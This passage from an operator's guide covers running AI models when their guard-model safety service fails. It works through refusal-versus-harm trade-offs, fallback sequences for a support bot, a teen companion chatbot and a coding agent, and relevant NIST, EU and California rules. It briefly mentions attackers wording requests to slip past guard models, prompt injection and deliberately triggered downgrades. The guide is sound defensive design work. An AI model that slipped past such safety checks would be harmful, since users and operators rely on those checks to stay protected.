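An operator can't take c₁ and c₂ from a vendor's published results, because those usually include blunt requests that the main model would refuse anyway. The operator can get a better estimate by running a set of harmful prompts through the main model, keeping the ones it answers, and testing the guard model on those.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

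| Change to the example | Refusals per harm prevented, no check to guard model | Refusals per harm prevented, guard model to total refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 3,217 |
| Ten times as many harmful requests | 4 | 322 |
| Main model refuses 95% of harmful requests | 171 | 12,869 |
| Main model refuses none of them | 9 | 643 |
| Guard model stops 30 of the 100 harms, not 70 | 100 | 1,379 |
| Guard model blocks 10% of harmless requests, not 3% | 142 | 2,985 |

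The row with ten times as many harmful requests assumes that harmless traffic stays the same. It shows why an operator might reasonably keep a chat assistant open during an ordinary fault but close it during an attack, even with the same guard model in place. In a real attack, several assumptions could change at once. If harmful traffic rises tenfold and attackers also word their requests so that the guard model stops only 30% of them, total refusal turns away about 138 harmless requests for each harm prevented.

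The row in which the main model refuses nothing is relevant to operators who serve fine-tuned models, which may have lost their refusals. A guard model helps these assistants more, so their operators should be more willing to stop service when it is unavailable.

The formula can also cover held requests if the operator counts a request as blocked whenever the user leaves before the answer arrives. By that count, holding blocks almost no requests in an overnight batch job, but in live chat it blocks nearly as many as refusing would.

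### When one harm outweighs the rest

The formula counts all harms equally, however serious they are. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Of the 30 harms the guard model misses, 29 might be insults or bad advice and one might be real help with a biological weapon.

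Suppose an ordinary harm is as bad as 100 wrongly refused requests, and a catastrophic one is as bad as ten million. If one missed harm in 1,000 is catastrophic, the average harm is as bad as about 10,100 refusals. That is well above 3,217, so the operator should refuse everything. If the share is one in 10,000, the average falls to about 1,100, and the operator should keep serving. The decision depends on how rare catastrophic harms are, which an operator can't determine from its own records. Even at one in 1,000, an operator that went through 20 such outages would have a 55% chance of never seeing a catastrophic harm, and might conclude that its fallback was safe.

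Applying the formula to each category of harm separately is usually better. Suppose 1,000 of the harmless requests concern dangerous germs or poisons, and the guard model already blocks 30 of them. Refusing the whole topic would block 970 more harmless requests, while closing the assistant would block 96,515 more. A broad keyword list can block much of the topic, and an operator who intends to refuse all of it has already accepted losing the harmless questions. The list will still miss disguised requests. To guard against those, the operator could switch to a model that isn't capable enough to give dangerous help.

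An operator who looks only at the overall false-alarm rate would also miss that some users are blocked far more often than others. The guard model in the example blocks 3% of harmless requests. If 4,975 of the harmless requests are in German and the model blocks 995 of them, one in five of those German requests fails.

### Sequences for three assistants

The best time to stop an assistant is when it loses the last control over the worst thing it could plausibly do. A time limit is a useful addition, but a companion chatbot with a half-hour limit should still stop as soon as it loses its only self-harm check.

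| | Shop's support bot | Companion chatbot used by teenagers | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as verdicts stop | Chat with the local guard model. Order lookups continue, and refund requests wait | Chat with the local guard model at a strict self-harm setting. No role-play or images, and a helpline notice for everyone | Read code, edit files that have a saved history, run tests the user has already allowed |
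| If the outage continues | A menu with vetted answers and order status | No new conversations. Current ones get a few minutes to finish | List the blocked actions. A named engineer approves any that can't wait |
| Stop when | The bot can't confirm who the customer is | No working check covers self-harm in both messages and answers | The next useful step needs a blocked action, or the sandbox or file history fails |

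The shop's bot is the easiest case. Its likely failures are giving a rude answer, inventing a refund offer or leaking a customer's order details. A customer who is wrongly refused can phone the shop or come back later. Neither kind of mistake is usually serious, so the shop can choose mainly by cost. A small shop may skip the guard model and go straight to the menu.

The bot should stop if it can't confirm identities. The guard model wouldn't help, because an order summary with a name and address is a normal answer, and nothing in its text shows that the wrong person is reading it. While the bot is stopped, the shop can display a fixed page with its phone number, opening hours and a contact form.

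The companion chatbot is the hardest of the three because both kinds of mistake can hurt someone. An unchecked answer might encourage a suicidal teenager, and a wrongly blocked message might cut off one who had finally decided to talk. This makes the exchange rate in the formula very uncertain, since some refusals could do as much harm as they prevent.

The local guard model should therefore run alone only briefly, particularly since small guard models often miss softly worded requests. It has to check each answer before the user sees it, even if the app normally streams its text. The operator should also send the guard model test prompts about self-harm, written in teenage slang, before it takes over and every few minutes afterwards.

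Ending current conversations gradually gives the user time to read an explanation and save a helpline number. But if the self-harm check fails completely, the operator should stop the assistant from generating replies at once. The app can still display a message, written in advance by someone trained in crisis support, that explains the fault and gives the helpline number. If the operator has human responders, the message can offer a way to reach them. Stopping without a message would be worse, because a user may take the silence personally.

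The coding agent's risk comes from what it does to files, servers and accounts, and most of that work can wait. Blocking risky actions usually just delays the user, so the operator can be strict as soon as a safety verdict is missing. If the prompt injection check is also down, the agent should stop opening material from strangers, such as web pages and public bug reports.

The agent should also stop once it runs out of useful safe work. An agent that can't run the tests may write 40 more files on top of a mistake in the first one, and the user will have to fix them all. When it stops, it should save its progress, leave a short list of the actions it needs, and run any clean-up steps that the operator approved in advance. If the sandbox or the file history fails, the reason for letting the agent continue is also gone.

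The bot and the companion app should move to their stricter steps sooner when the cause of the outage is unknown, because of the downgrade problem. The coding agent's limits depend less on guessing what a message means, so an attacker gains less from triggering them.

### What standards and laws require

None of the main official texts specifically covers the loss of an assistant's safety service, but several apply to parts of the problem. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of controls, used mainly by US federal agencies, with blanks that each organisation fills in. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out the main part of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST is now revising. The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the EU AI Act's robustness rules, which apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.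 The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots and, according to Digital Policy Alert, took effect on 1 January 2026.

| Text | What it requires | What it leaves to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Control CP-12, safe mode | Entering a restricted mode when defined conditions arise | The conditions and the restrictions |
| Control SC-24, fail in known state | Failing to a defined state while preserving defined information | Which failures, which state and which information |
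| Control SI-17, fail-safe procedures | Following a set procedure when a listed failure occurs | The failures and the steps |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Nothing binding. One recommended outcome is a system that "can fail safely" | How it fails safely, and how much risk is tolerable |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems that are as resilient as possible to faults | Whether to have a backup plan |
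| California's SB 243 | A self-harm protocol as a condition of running the chatbot | How the protocol works during an outage |

An operator could satisfy the NIST controls by failing open or failing closed, provided that it had chosen the response in advance. The guidance for SI-17 lists possible steps after a failure, including restarting the system, shutting down processes, contacting staff and doing nothing. A gateway that lets messages through because a programmer forgot to handle an error would not satisfy SI-17.

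CP-12 is the closest official equivalent to a degraded mode. The system can enter the safe mode automatically, or staff can switch it on. CP-12's guidance covers systems that support critical work, such as running nuclear power plants and air traffic control, so few chatbot operators would think to consult it. myctrl.tools' *Fail In Known State* lists SC-24 among the controls for high-impact systems. SC-24's requirement to preserve information suits agents well, since an outage can stop them halfway through a task.

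A less obvious control, CP-13, supports using a local guard model. It calls for alternative security mechanisms when the main one is unavailable, though NIST accepts that these may be less effective. Because alternatives are costly, NIST limits them to critical security functions. By that reasoning, an operator might pay for a backup to its self-harm check but not to its profanity filter. CP-10 covers recovery, and its guidance includes switching off the temporary measures. Operators can easily neglect this step when a stricter threshold or an emergency keyword list seems harmless.

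NIST (2026) plans to adapt the catalogue to AI in a series of guides, including volumes on generative AI and on agents. It expects to publish drafts through 2026 and 2027 and finish the series in 2027. NIST describes the aim as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so the guides will probably be more useful for an agent that might leak files than for a chatbot that might give dangerous advice.

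The AI Risk Management Framework also recommends contingency processes for failures in outside AI systems that an organisation considers high-risk. A rented guard model could easily qualify. The framework recommends that organisations decide who can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, and that they tell affected people about incidents. NIST lets users choose which parts of the framework to apply, so an operator could adopt it and still have no plan for an outage.

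Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take technical and organisational measures against faults, but it leaves the method open. Providers may use redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". They must also declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't specify whether a weaker backup mode needs separate figures. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

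The article does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. Annex III includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. The rules would normally cover an assistant that ranks job applicants but not a shop's support bot. Most systems already on the market when the rules start will be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

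The same regulation added a ban that applies from 2 December 2026 and is not limited to high-risk systems. Providers may not offer an AI system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union gives prompt guardrails, content classifiers and refusal training as examples of possible safeguards, but does not address what happens when one of them is down. A provider whose image generator relies on an outside filter would take a legal risk by failing open. Pausing image generation until the filter returns avoids that risk, and users lose only one feature.

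SB 243 has the most direct consequences for an outage. An operator may not let its companion chatbot engage with users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details. For users it knows are minors, the operator must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and give reminders at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. These duties still apply when a rented check is down. The law excludes bots used only for customer service or technical assistance, so it probably doesn't cover the shop's bot or the coding agent.

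The law does not say whether "maintaining" a protocol during an outage means having a procedure in place or having one that is working at that moment. If a court took the stricter view, a companion chatbot would have to stop whenever its self-harm check failed, unless a fallback did the same job. The sequence for the companion app is designed to meet the stricter standard, though a court might still find a small guard model inadequate. The operator should include the fallback in its published protocol. Showing a helpline notice to everyone would probably satisfy the duty to refer users, but it would not stop the chatbot from writing harmful content.

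Someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. An operator that shows the helpline notice to every user during an outage should log those notices separately, or a two-hour outage could look like a surge in suicidal users.
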